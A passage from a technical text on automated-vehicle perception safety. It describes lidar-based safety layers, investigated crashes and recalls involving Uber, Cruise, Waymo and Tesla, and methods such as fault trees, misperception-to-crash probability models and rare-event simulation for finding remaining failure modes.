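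The algorithm works through the lidar points one vertical column at a time. On a flat road, successive beams hit the ground at increasing distances, and the line from one point to the next is nearly level. When a beam hits an upright surface, the line turns sharply upwards. The algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can calculate in advance how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance, which they can't do for a learned detector.

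The safety layer then compares its obstacles with Apollo's object list. If Apollo has missed an obstacle and the car could hit it within the time needed to stop, the safety layer applies the brakes. The guarantee holds up to a maximum speed

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high. The limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

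The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. In the paper's measurements, the slowest detection took 0.038 seconds and the slowest comparison and override took 0.010 seconds, not counting the wait for a new lidar scan. Together, these delays lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second. A total delay of 0.3 seconds, which would also allow time for the scan and for brake pressure to build up, lowers it to 15.7 metres per second, or 56 km/h.

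Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. It detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, according to the automatic count. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the labels were inaccurate in 153 cases and that the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes in the remaining 10, so they counted no real misses. Zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.04 per cent with 95 per cent confidence if the objects were independent, but the same vehicle appears in many successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that. The test did not count false alarms.

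They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. When they deleted that vehicle from Apollo's list and the car started below the speed limit, the results matched those of a car that braked as hard as possible from the start. Above the limit there were more collisions. Some of the successful stops at these speeds happened because false alarms from the safety layer made the car brake early.

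The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also requires a lidar echo from every solid surface, which rules out very absorbent or transparent objects. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze reduces the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze, which would limit the speed to about 44 km/h. In dense fog it would shrink to 1 metre, but the simulated lidar's beams hit the road no closer than 3.9 metres away. The algorithm would then have no ground points to use for comparison, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

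On the dim street, the check would probably detect the person in the dark coat and brake, because the car is travelling at 50 km/h and her lidar echo is clear. But she is walking into the lane, so the formal guarantee does not cover her.

### The cost of false alarms

A check that brakes for every unmatched obstacle may make the car unpleasant to ride in and, in traffic, dangerous to follow. In one trial by Bansal and colleagues, with an obstacle in the next lane, the safety layer caused some extra braking even though Apollo had no injected fault. This happened mainly at the start, when the safety layer detected the obstacle before Apollo did. The effect on speed was small, but the car was initially moving at only 1 metre per second and the road had no other traffic.

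A later design is meant to reduce such interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original as too conservative because its only override is a full stop. The new safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores all others. It can also send the obstacle's position to the planner and request a new path. If the new path passes the safety check, the car follows it; otherwise, the car brakes.

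The safety layer determines which lane an obstacle is in by using lane boundaries from the learned model it is supposed to check. Safety engineers usually forbid this because an error in the model could then disable the check. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other's outputs. They prove that, under this condition, a failure of the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision. The safety layer may not use any function that feeds the obstacle detector, because an error in that function could make both layers fail.

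The risk is also calculated for the case where the lane detector and the obstacle detector are both wrong. Here f₁ is the probability that a lane error causes unsafe driving, f₂ is the probability that an obstacle error does, and f₃ is the probability that a lane error also disables the safety layer. The example in the last column uses f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Probability of unsafe driving when both are wrong | Example |
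|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.7 |

The new design is therefore less safe than the old one when both detectors fail. Bansal and colleagues accept this in exchange for less unnecessary braking, and argue that neither design's guarantee covers such double failures. They also state that a lane error introduces no new failure modes. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because if the lane boundary is in the wrong place, the new safety layer may ignore an obstacle that the old one would have braked for.

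How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together. In the paper's main experiment, both outputs come from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network that uses the same camera images and lidar points for both. Neither output feeds into the other, so the pair meets the formal condition, but low sun or a faulty image could still make both wrong. Calculating how often the design fails would require their errors to be statistically independent, although the proof does not.

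The tests have not yet covered the complete design in one vehicle. Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator, in daylight and clear weather without other traffic, and tested the requests for a new path in a different simulator, nuPlan. Like its predecessor, the design assumes that obstacles are stationary. A person standing on the kerb is outside the car's lane, so the safety layer may release the accelerator or ignore her until she steps into it.

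## Crashes and recalls traced from sensor to vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's recorded data and could trace the failure from the sensors to the brakes.

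Most later cases are less well documented. The main sources are recall filings, which manufacturers write themselves and submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For an automated car, a recall often means a software update, which the company may finish before it files.

### Tempe, March 2018

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. The table shows how its software classified the pedestrian and predicted her path.

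| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
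| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past motion and from a "goal" that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated the woman as a new object with no past motion and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that her goal, like that of a vehicle or bicycle, was to follow the lane. The software did not predict in either case that she would keep walking from left to right, although the sensors were recording her doing so.

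The software never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking. The report is not entirely consistent on this point, because it also notes that the software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and in the standards' terms this was a performance insufficiency without a fault.

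The software defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, a car travelling at 71 km/h needs about 41 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the Volvo was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment would still have left room to stop within the limits.

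The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. It began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, avoiding the collision still required more braking than the limits allowed, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. The software therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

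Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. If full braking had begun at once, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, leaving almost no margin. The car might therefore have just been able to avoid the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but the software's limits made that impossible.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said this was because the radars operated on the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed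 ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit, but it suggests that Volvo's system would have been useful as a second check.

The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile (18-kilometre) loop about 50,000 times, which would total about 900,000 kilometres if every drive were a full circuit. That experience shows how the software handled ordinary traffic there, but it is weak evidence about an uncommon event such as someone walking a bicycle across the road at night.

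The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her. She had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

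After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's motion history when its class changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available during automated driving. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied in detail, and it is little evidence of how the new rules handle other unusual road users.

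### Cruise, October 2023

In the Tempe crash, the software failed to predict a collision. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, responded wrongly after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) adds that the taxi detected that collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting the woman. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

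The taxi then lost track of her. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view, and the left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped. Its software registered the impact but classified it as a side collision instead of a frontal one, so the taxi pulled over when it should have stayed stopped, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. It also misjudged the taxi's position and did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. If the software had located the taxi correctly, the taxi might have been less likely to move, though the published accounts do not settle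 this. Exponent found no problem with the vehicle's sensors or maintenance.

Pulling over is normally a reasonable way to reach a minimal-risk condition, but here the safest manoeuvre depended on whether someone was under the car. In its recall filing of 7 November 2023, which NHTSA later quoted, Cruise acknowledged that the same error could occur if one of its cars hit someone low on the ground ahead of it. The recall covered software on 950 vehicles. The design exposed the whole fleet to this error, although the sequence of events that led to it was very unusual.

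The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had moved a second time. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent (Koopman, 2024). Koopman's study of the crash draws on an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The investigation has two parts: a law firm's report, which deals largely with who knew what and who told whom, and Exponent's technical analysis, which Cruise published with redactions.

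### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane on its right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with NHTSA, attributes them to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's future motion, which implies that the cars had detected the pickup. Trackers often assume that a towed vehicle follows the one in front. That assumption would have placed the pickup behind the tow truck and out of the Waymo car's lane, but the filing does not give the path the software predicted.

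Waymo described the configuration as "exceptionally rare", which may be true of traffic as a whole. Once the tow truck was on the road, however, that estimate was no longer useful for a Waymo car in that part of Phoenix. The second car had the same software and met the same object, so whatever made the first car fail was likely to make the second fail too. This is the common-cause problem between vehicles instead of between sensors. Cars with identical software might all make the same mistake about the pickup, without the variation in interpretation expected among human drivers.

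A fleet has the advantage that one correction can reach every car. Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions on 15 December 2023, started installing a fix on 20 December, and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. Waymo (2024) says it decided to file a voluntary recall after its own analysis and further talks with the regulator. By then, the affected cars already had the new software. The filing doesn't mention earlier cases of this kind or indicate that the engineers had considered a vehicle towed in this way.

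### Flooded roads and freeway construction

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show that a car can detect a hazard and still drive into it. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

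The filing does not explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. One plausible reason is that most standing water is shallow, while stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. Slowing down is often a good response to an uncertain obstacle, but it helps much less if the car continues into deep water, where it can float even after entering slowly.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles across both generations of Waymo's driving system then in use. On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced "additional" restrictions at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood. The word "additional" implies that Waymo already had some weather limits, so its engineers presumably knew that floods were a hazard. The new restrictions narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how a car responds to deep water. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still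 developing the final remedy. The Next Web (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "identified an area of improvement" and was adding further safeguards.

The second recall concerned freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. According to the filing, the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

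On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. Not recognising the zone would be a failure in perception or in the interpretation of sensor data, while recognising it but giving another hazard priority would be a failure in planning. The "and/or" leaves open which of these occurred in each car.

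The remedy addresses both by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows a car that detects it may be in one, so the car can reduce its speed after recognising a few cones but not the whole closure. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to allow more help from remote staff.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the update by 29 June. The events again clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. A first countermeasure can be too narrow. The April measures dealt with the kind of closure seen in Phoenix, but a month later other cars entered construction zones in a different way.

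### School buses, before and after the fix

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still active.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car move off to let it pass.

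The features that caused the cars to move already existed, but Waymo states that they led to this behaviour only after the prediction software changed. Each part may have worked as intended on its own. A test of the new prediction method could have shown that it was more accurate overall without revealing that, combined with an old rule, it made cars pass school buses.

Waymo's first known event of this type was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such incidents, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. On 2 December, after the update was complete, it decided to conduct a recall.

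Waymo cars continued to pass school buses, and one later incident had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

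In this case the software had stopped the car and requested the missing information. The mistake came from the remote assistant, whose role was to resolve the uncertainty. The November 2025 correction changed how the car balances waiting against blocking traffic, and there is no reason to expect it to prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The hazardous behaviour was the same as in the autumn, but the failure mode was different. The NTSB published its preliminary account in March, while the investigation was still open.

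In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the reported school bus violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta schools had recorded six. NHTSA also wants to identify "the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

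The fix may have reduced violations even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, whereas the query opened almost a year after the update. If the update cut the monthly rate of violations by three quarters, eight school months after it would produce as many violations as the two months before it. A larger fleet or more attention from schools would also raise the later count. But a complete fix would have left almost no violations, so the problem must have continued in some form.

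Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later violations may have occurred mainly between November and March. The lack of citations is also weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because schools were closed for part of the time since March and police do not issue a citation for every violation.

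Waymo's engineers had found and removed one cause of the cars passing school buses, but the behaviour had at least one other cause. To move the scenario out of ISO 21448's known, hazardous area, the engineers also needed evidence that the cars no longer passed school buses.

### Tesla in poor visibility

All of Waymo's recalls concern cars with several types of sensor. Tesla began changing from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to Just Auto, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates. This software is important because cars with only cameras have no other type of sensor to detect what the cameras miss.

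In October 2024, NHTSA started investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software performs in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Despite its name, FSD (Supervised) is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The document opening that analysis describes the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

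In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", as quoted by Electrek, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Just Auto quotes the agency as finding that in several cases FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". In these cases, therefore, the software that processes the camera images missed a vehicle, and the monitor that should have detected the impaired visibility did not respond in time. Both relied on the same impaired images.

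Radar would probably have helped in some of these crashes, because glare doesn't affect it, but less reliably when the vehicle ahead had stopped. NHTSA has not published a comparison with similar cars that have radar.

Tesla's engineers knew about the weakness before the investigation reached its current stage. According to Briefly, a news aggregator, the company started developing an update to the detection software in 2024 after a fatal crash in 2023, but NHTSA did not know which vehicles had received it. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a July article by 凤凰网科技 that summarises a report by Electrek, adds that NHTSA had requested material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The document's title is suggestive, but it does not establish what the engineers had concluded or whether their managers agreed.

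NHTSA has not announced a final finding. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. A newer crash may be relevant. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed his account or found that poor visibility contributed.

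### Who knew what

The table sorts these cases into Madala and Do's four classes, which neither NTSB nor NHTSA uses. Several entries depend on inference because the documents do not record what the engineers had discussed. The column for engineers covers the time before the event.

| Case | Engineers | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Unknown known: they wrote the rule that dropped motion history but apparently did not work out its effect on someone whose class kept changing | Unknown known: radar and lidar had measured her, but the software did not use her past motion |
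| Cruise | Probably an unknown known: pulling over was a designed response, and its danger to a person under the car follows from the design | Unknown known: it had tracked her before the impact, and a camera still showed her legs |
| Towed pickup | Unknown unknown: nothing suggests that they had considered this configuration | Unknown unknown: it had no correct prediction and no sign that the prediction was doubtful |
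| Flooded road | Known unknown: they limited driving in bad weather but had not solved the problem of deep water | Unknown known: it detected the water and drove on |
| Construction, May 2026 | Known unknown: similar events in April had revealed a weakness | Unknown unknown if it failed to recognise the zone; unknown known if it recognised the zone but gave it too little weight |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Unknown unknown: the combined effect of two features appeared after release | Unknown known: it stopped for the bus and then moved off |
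| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Known known as a behaviour; it is unclear whether they had foreseen this cause | Known unknown: it asked whether the signals were active |
| Tesla | Known unknown: they had built a detector for poor visibility and were revising it | Unknown unknown: it did not recognise that its view was impaired |

Some entries are debatable. The NTSB's phrase "anticipated safety risk" could mean that Uber had recognised the limitation in general, which would make it a known unknown. The flooded road does not fit any class well, because the car detected the flooding and slowed down in response. Calling this an unknown known treats the car as if it had not responded, when its response was inadequate.

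In at least four of the eight rows, a sensor or software had registered the person, water or bus before the car made the wrong decision. Improving the detector alone would not have corrected the rule that discarded motion history in Tempe or the rule that made Waymo's cars move out of the way of school buses. These cases support analysing the whole vehicle as well as each learned model.

### What the documents leave out

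The table has no column for the learned models because the documents contain too little about them. The NTSB published a sequence of classifications but no confidence scores, and Waymo's four filings include neither. Each filing has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in three and marked "not reported" in the fourth. The defect descriptions and chronologies provide some explanation, but they do not show which sensor detected an object, when fusion accepted it, or what alternatives the planner considered. Readers often cannot tell whether a prediction came from a neural network or a hand-written rule.

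The companies also have a commercial and legal interest in how they describe their failures. An accurate filing can still emphasise that a situation was rare or that nobody was hurt. The NTSB's Tempe report is stronger evidence because its investigators examined the recorded data themselves and checked data from the Volvo's own modules against Uber's records of the car's motion.

Published incidents are also a selected sample. NHTSA's count for Tesla comes from mandatory crash reports and the media, and a driver who brakes in time after FSD fails to detect a car may never report it. The school bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras, and districts without them will record fewer violations even if the vehicles behave the same way. When NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo and school buses in October 2025, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly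 because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The sample is also biased towards failures that investigators can reconstruct. If radar measures a person and the planner ignores her, the measurement may remain in the log, but if every sensor misses her, there may be no record unless the car hits her or a witness reports a near miss. This may partly explain the high proportion of unknown knowns in the table. Crash reports also leave out the times when one sensor missed a person and another made the car brake, so the sample cannot show how often a second channel prevents a collision.

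## Finding unknown failure modes and estimating how many remain

Many of the failures behind the recalls became known only after a car had hit something or broken a traffic rule. Engineers try to find failure modes earlier, through analysis, simulation and recorded driving, and then to estimate how many they have missed.

### Working up from the component and down from the hazard

In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers start with a component, list the ways it can fail, and trace the effects of each failure up to the vehicle. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts this method to learned models. For each insufficiency in the model, engineers look for its causes, such as a gap in the training data, and for measures that remove the cause or stop the error from affecting the vehicle's behaviour. They also look for anything that weakens those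 measures, such as a shortage of the images needed to fill the gap. For a pedestrian detector, the first few lines of the analysis might look like this:

| Failure mode | Immediate effect | Possible effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a person in one frame | The tracker predicts her position | None |
| Misses her in many successive frames | The tracker drops her | Does not brake, unless another channel reports her |
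| Classifies her as a signpost | The planner expects her to stay still | Brakes too late if she walks into the lane |
| Places her a metre to one side | Fusion may not match the camera and lidar detections | Does not brake if the fusion rule requires both |

The opposite method starts with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a person in its lane, and works down to the causes. Engineers often draw the result as a fault tree. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. Suppose the camera misses 5 per cent of people, the lidar misses 10 per cent, and the car brakes if either detects someone. The two misses go under an AND gate, which gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 if they are independent. If the planner also mishandles one correctly reported person in 1,000, adding that cause under an OR gate raises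 the probability of not braking to about 0.006.

A Bayesian network can include a cause that affects both sensors. Suppose fog is present in 2 per cent of encounters and makes each sensor miss half of the people, while the overall miss rates stay at 5 and 10 per cent. The probability that both miss the same person rises from 0.005 to 0.0087. Engineers can also use the network to infer the cause of a failure. If both sensors have missed someone, the probability that there was fog is 58 per cent, so fog is the first thing to check.

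Each direction can find failures that the other misses. Listing the detector's errors may reveal the misplaced pedestrian, which nobody had put in the fault tree. Starting from the hazard can reveal failures in which no component is faulty, as when two of Waymo's software features combined to make cars pass school buses.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) points out that triggering conditions need a new type of statistics, with defined units, limits and methods of measurement, which existing traffic, crash and weather records do not supply directly. Engineers also can't simply multiply the frequency of a scenario by the frequency of a triggering condition, because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues note, ISO 21448 requires them to account for the dependence between the two.

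The risk from a perception failure also depends on the rest of the car. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates accident risk from failures of perception and failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to drive. It concludes that the risk depends mainly on the policy's failure rate. In one experiment, the policy's failure probability is 0.001 when perception has failed and 0.000001 when perception has worked in time. With these values, the two cases contribute equally to the risk if perception fails for one hazard in 1,000. If perception fails for one in 100, the cases where it fails contribute ten times as much risk as those where it works, so the paper's conclusion holds only for cars with very reliable perception.

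### From a missed frame to a collision

Tests of a detector usually measure errors per frame, while a hazard analysis needs the probability of a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) connects the two by defining an error in a single frame, then a sequence of such errors, and then a driving scenario in which that sequence would make the car behave dangerously.

Their example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Failing to detect an approaching vehicle in one frame is probably harmless, because the tracker retains it from earlier frames. If the detector misses the vehicle for long enough, the software treats the road as clear and the car turns into the vehicle's path. Repeated errors in the vehicle's estimated position can have the same result by making the estimate of its speed wrong. Engineers use analysis and experiments to work out which sequences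 of errors are dangerous. When the other vehicle is approaching faster, fewer missed frames are enough to cause a dangerous turn.

The same error rate per frame can also produce very different probabilities of a dangerous sequence, depending on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues reason that position errors due to rain vary independently from frame to frame, whereas a surface that reflects laser light poorly causes an error in every frame.

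For each scenario i, the probability of a crash due to misperception is a product of three terms, and the total is

P(crash) = Σ_i P(crash | sequence i, scenario i) × P(sequence i | scenario i) × P(scenario i) + residual

The residual covers hazardous misperceptions that the analysis has not identified.

Salay and colleagues analysed a different scenario, in which a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. As in the earlier stopped-vehicle example, nine consecutive misses make the tracker drop the vehicle and five more can lead to a crash, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 in the longest approach. They measured how often the detector missed the vehicle ahead in the KITTI data and calculated an upper limit on that rate with 99 per cent confidence.

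| Scene | Frames tested | Missed (%) | Upper limit (%) | Limit on the probability of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 0.00206 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by their frequency gives a limit of about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart, and express the limit as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which corresponds to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres.

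This upper limit is deliberately cautious, and crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of it. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in others, but the limit for them is high because the test included only 67 such frames. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same miss rate, the total limit would have been about a ninth as high. The calculation is useful partly because it shows where more testing would help most.

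More seriously, the calculation treats misses in different frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual vehicle once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it, the car will crash in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. A sample of 1,546 frames could easily contain no such vehicle.

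They don't give a figure for the residual, but suggest a way to estimate it. NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, so an analysis based on it would miss 0.6 per cent. They point out that this assumes data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated cars. The recalls give reason to doubt that, since an automated car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, a failure that human drivers don't have.

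### Searching for failures in simulation

Random testing finds few failures in a system that is already fairly good. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one vehicle following another. For most combinations of speed and distance, abrupt braking by the vehicle in front causes no harm, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of developing safe automated cars to the rarity of dangerous events and the very large number of variables that describe a driving environment.

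A search needs a measure of danger. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses a function f(x) that is low when scenario x is dangerous, for instance because two vehicles come close to colliding. The aim is to estimate

p = P(f(X) < γ)

where X is a scenario drawn from ordinary traffic and γ is the limit below which a scenario counts as dangerous. The method needs no access to the driving software's code. It also ranks failures by how likely they are. Without this ranking, a search tends to return extreme situations, such as three pedestrians jumping in front of the car at once, that no driver could handle and that hardly ever occur.

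If one scenario in a million is dangerous, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million random simulations. An alternative, called splitting, needs far fewer. The software simulates a set of ordinary scenarios, keeps the most dangerous tenth, generates variations of those, and again keeps the most dangerous tenth. Six rounds of this reach one-in-a-million scenarios, because 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. Under ideal conditions, splitting achieves the same precision with about 32,000 runs.

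Such a search can find combinations that no engineer thought of, but only of things that the simulator contains. If nobody has modelled a person carrying a sheet of plasterboard, no number of runs will reveal that the car fails to brake for him. The simulator can also produce failures that would not occur on the road, for example because a detector trained on photographs responds badly to computer graphics. Engineers therefore have to reproduce a failure with recorded sensor data or on a test track before they count it as real.

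Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, writes that its software "actively searches the unknown space" and finds hazardous scenarios that the company has not yet encountered. To judge this claim, an outsider would need to know how many distinct types of failure the search found, how many of those types engineers reproduced outside the simulator, and how many the company already knew about.

### Grouping a model's errors

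Engineers can also look for patterns in errors they have already found. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, or 10 per cent. The 10,000 include 200 people with umbrellas, and the detector misses 80 of them. If umbrellas made no difference, it would miss about 20, so it probably has a specific weakness with this group.

If nobody has labelled umbrellas, software can group the missed people by how similar their images are in a neural network's internal features. An engineer then looks at each group and tries to name what its members have in common. This can reveal an attribute nobody had listed, but some groups have no obvious meaning.

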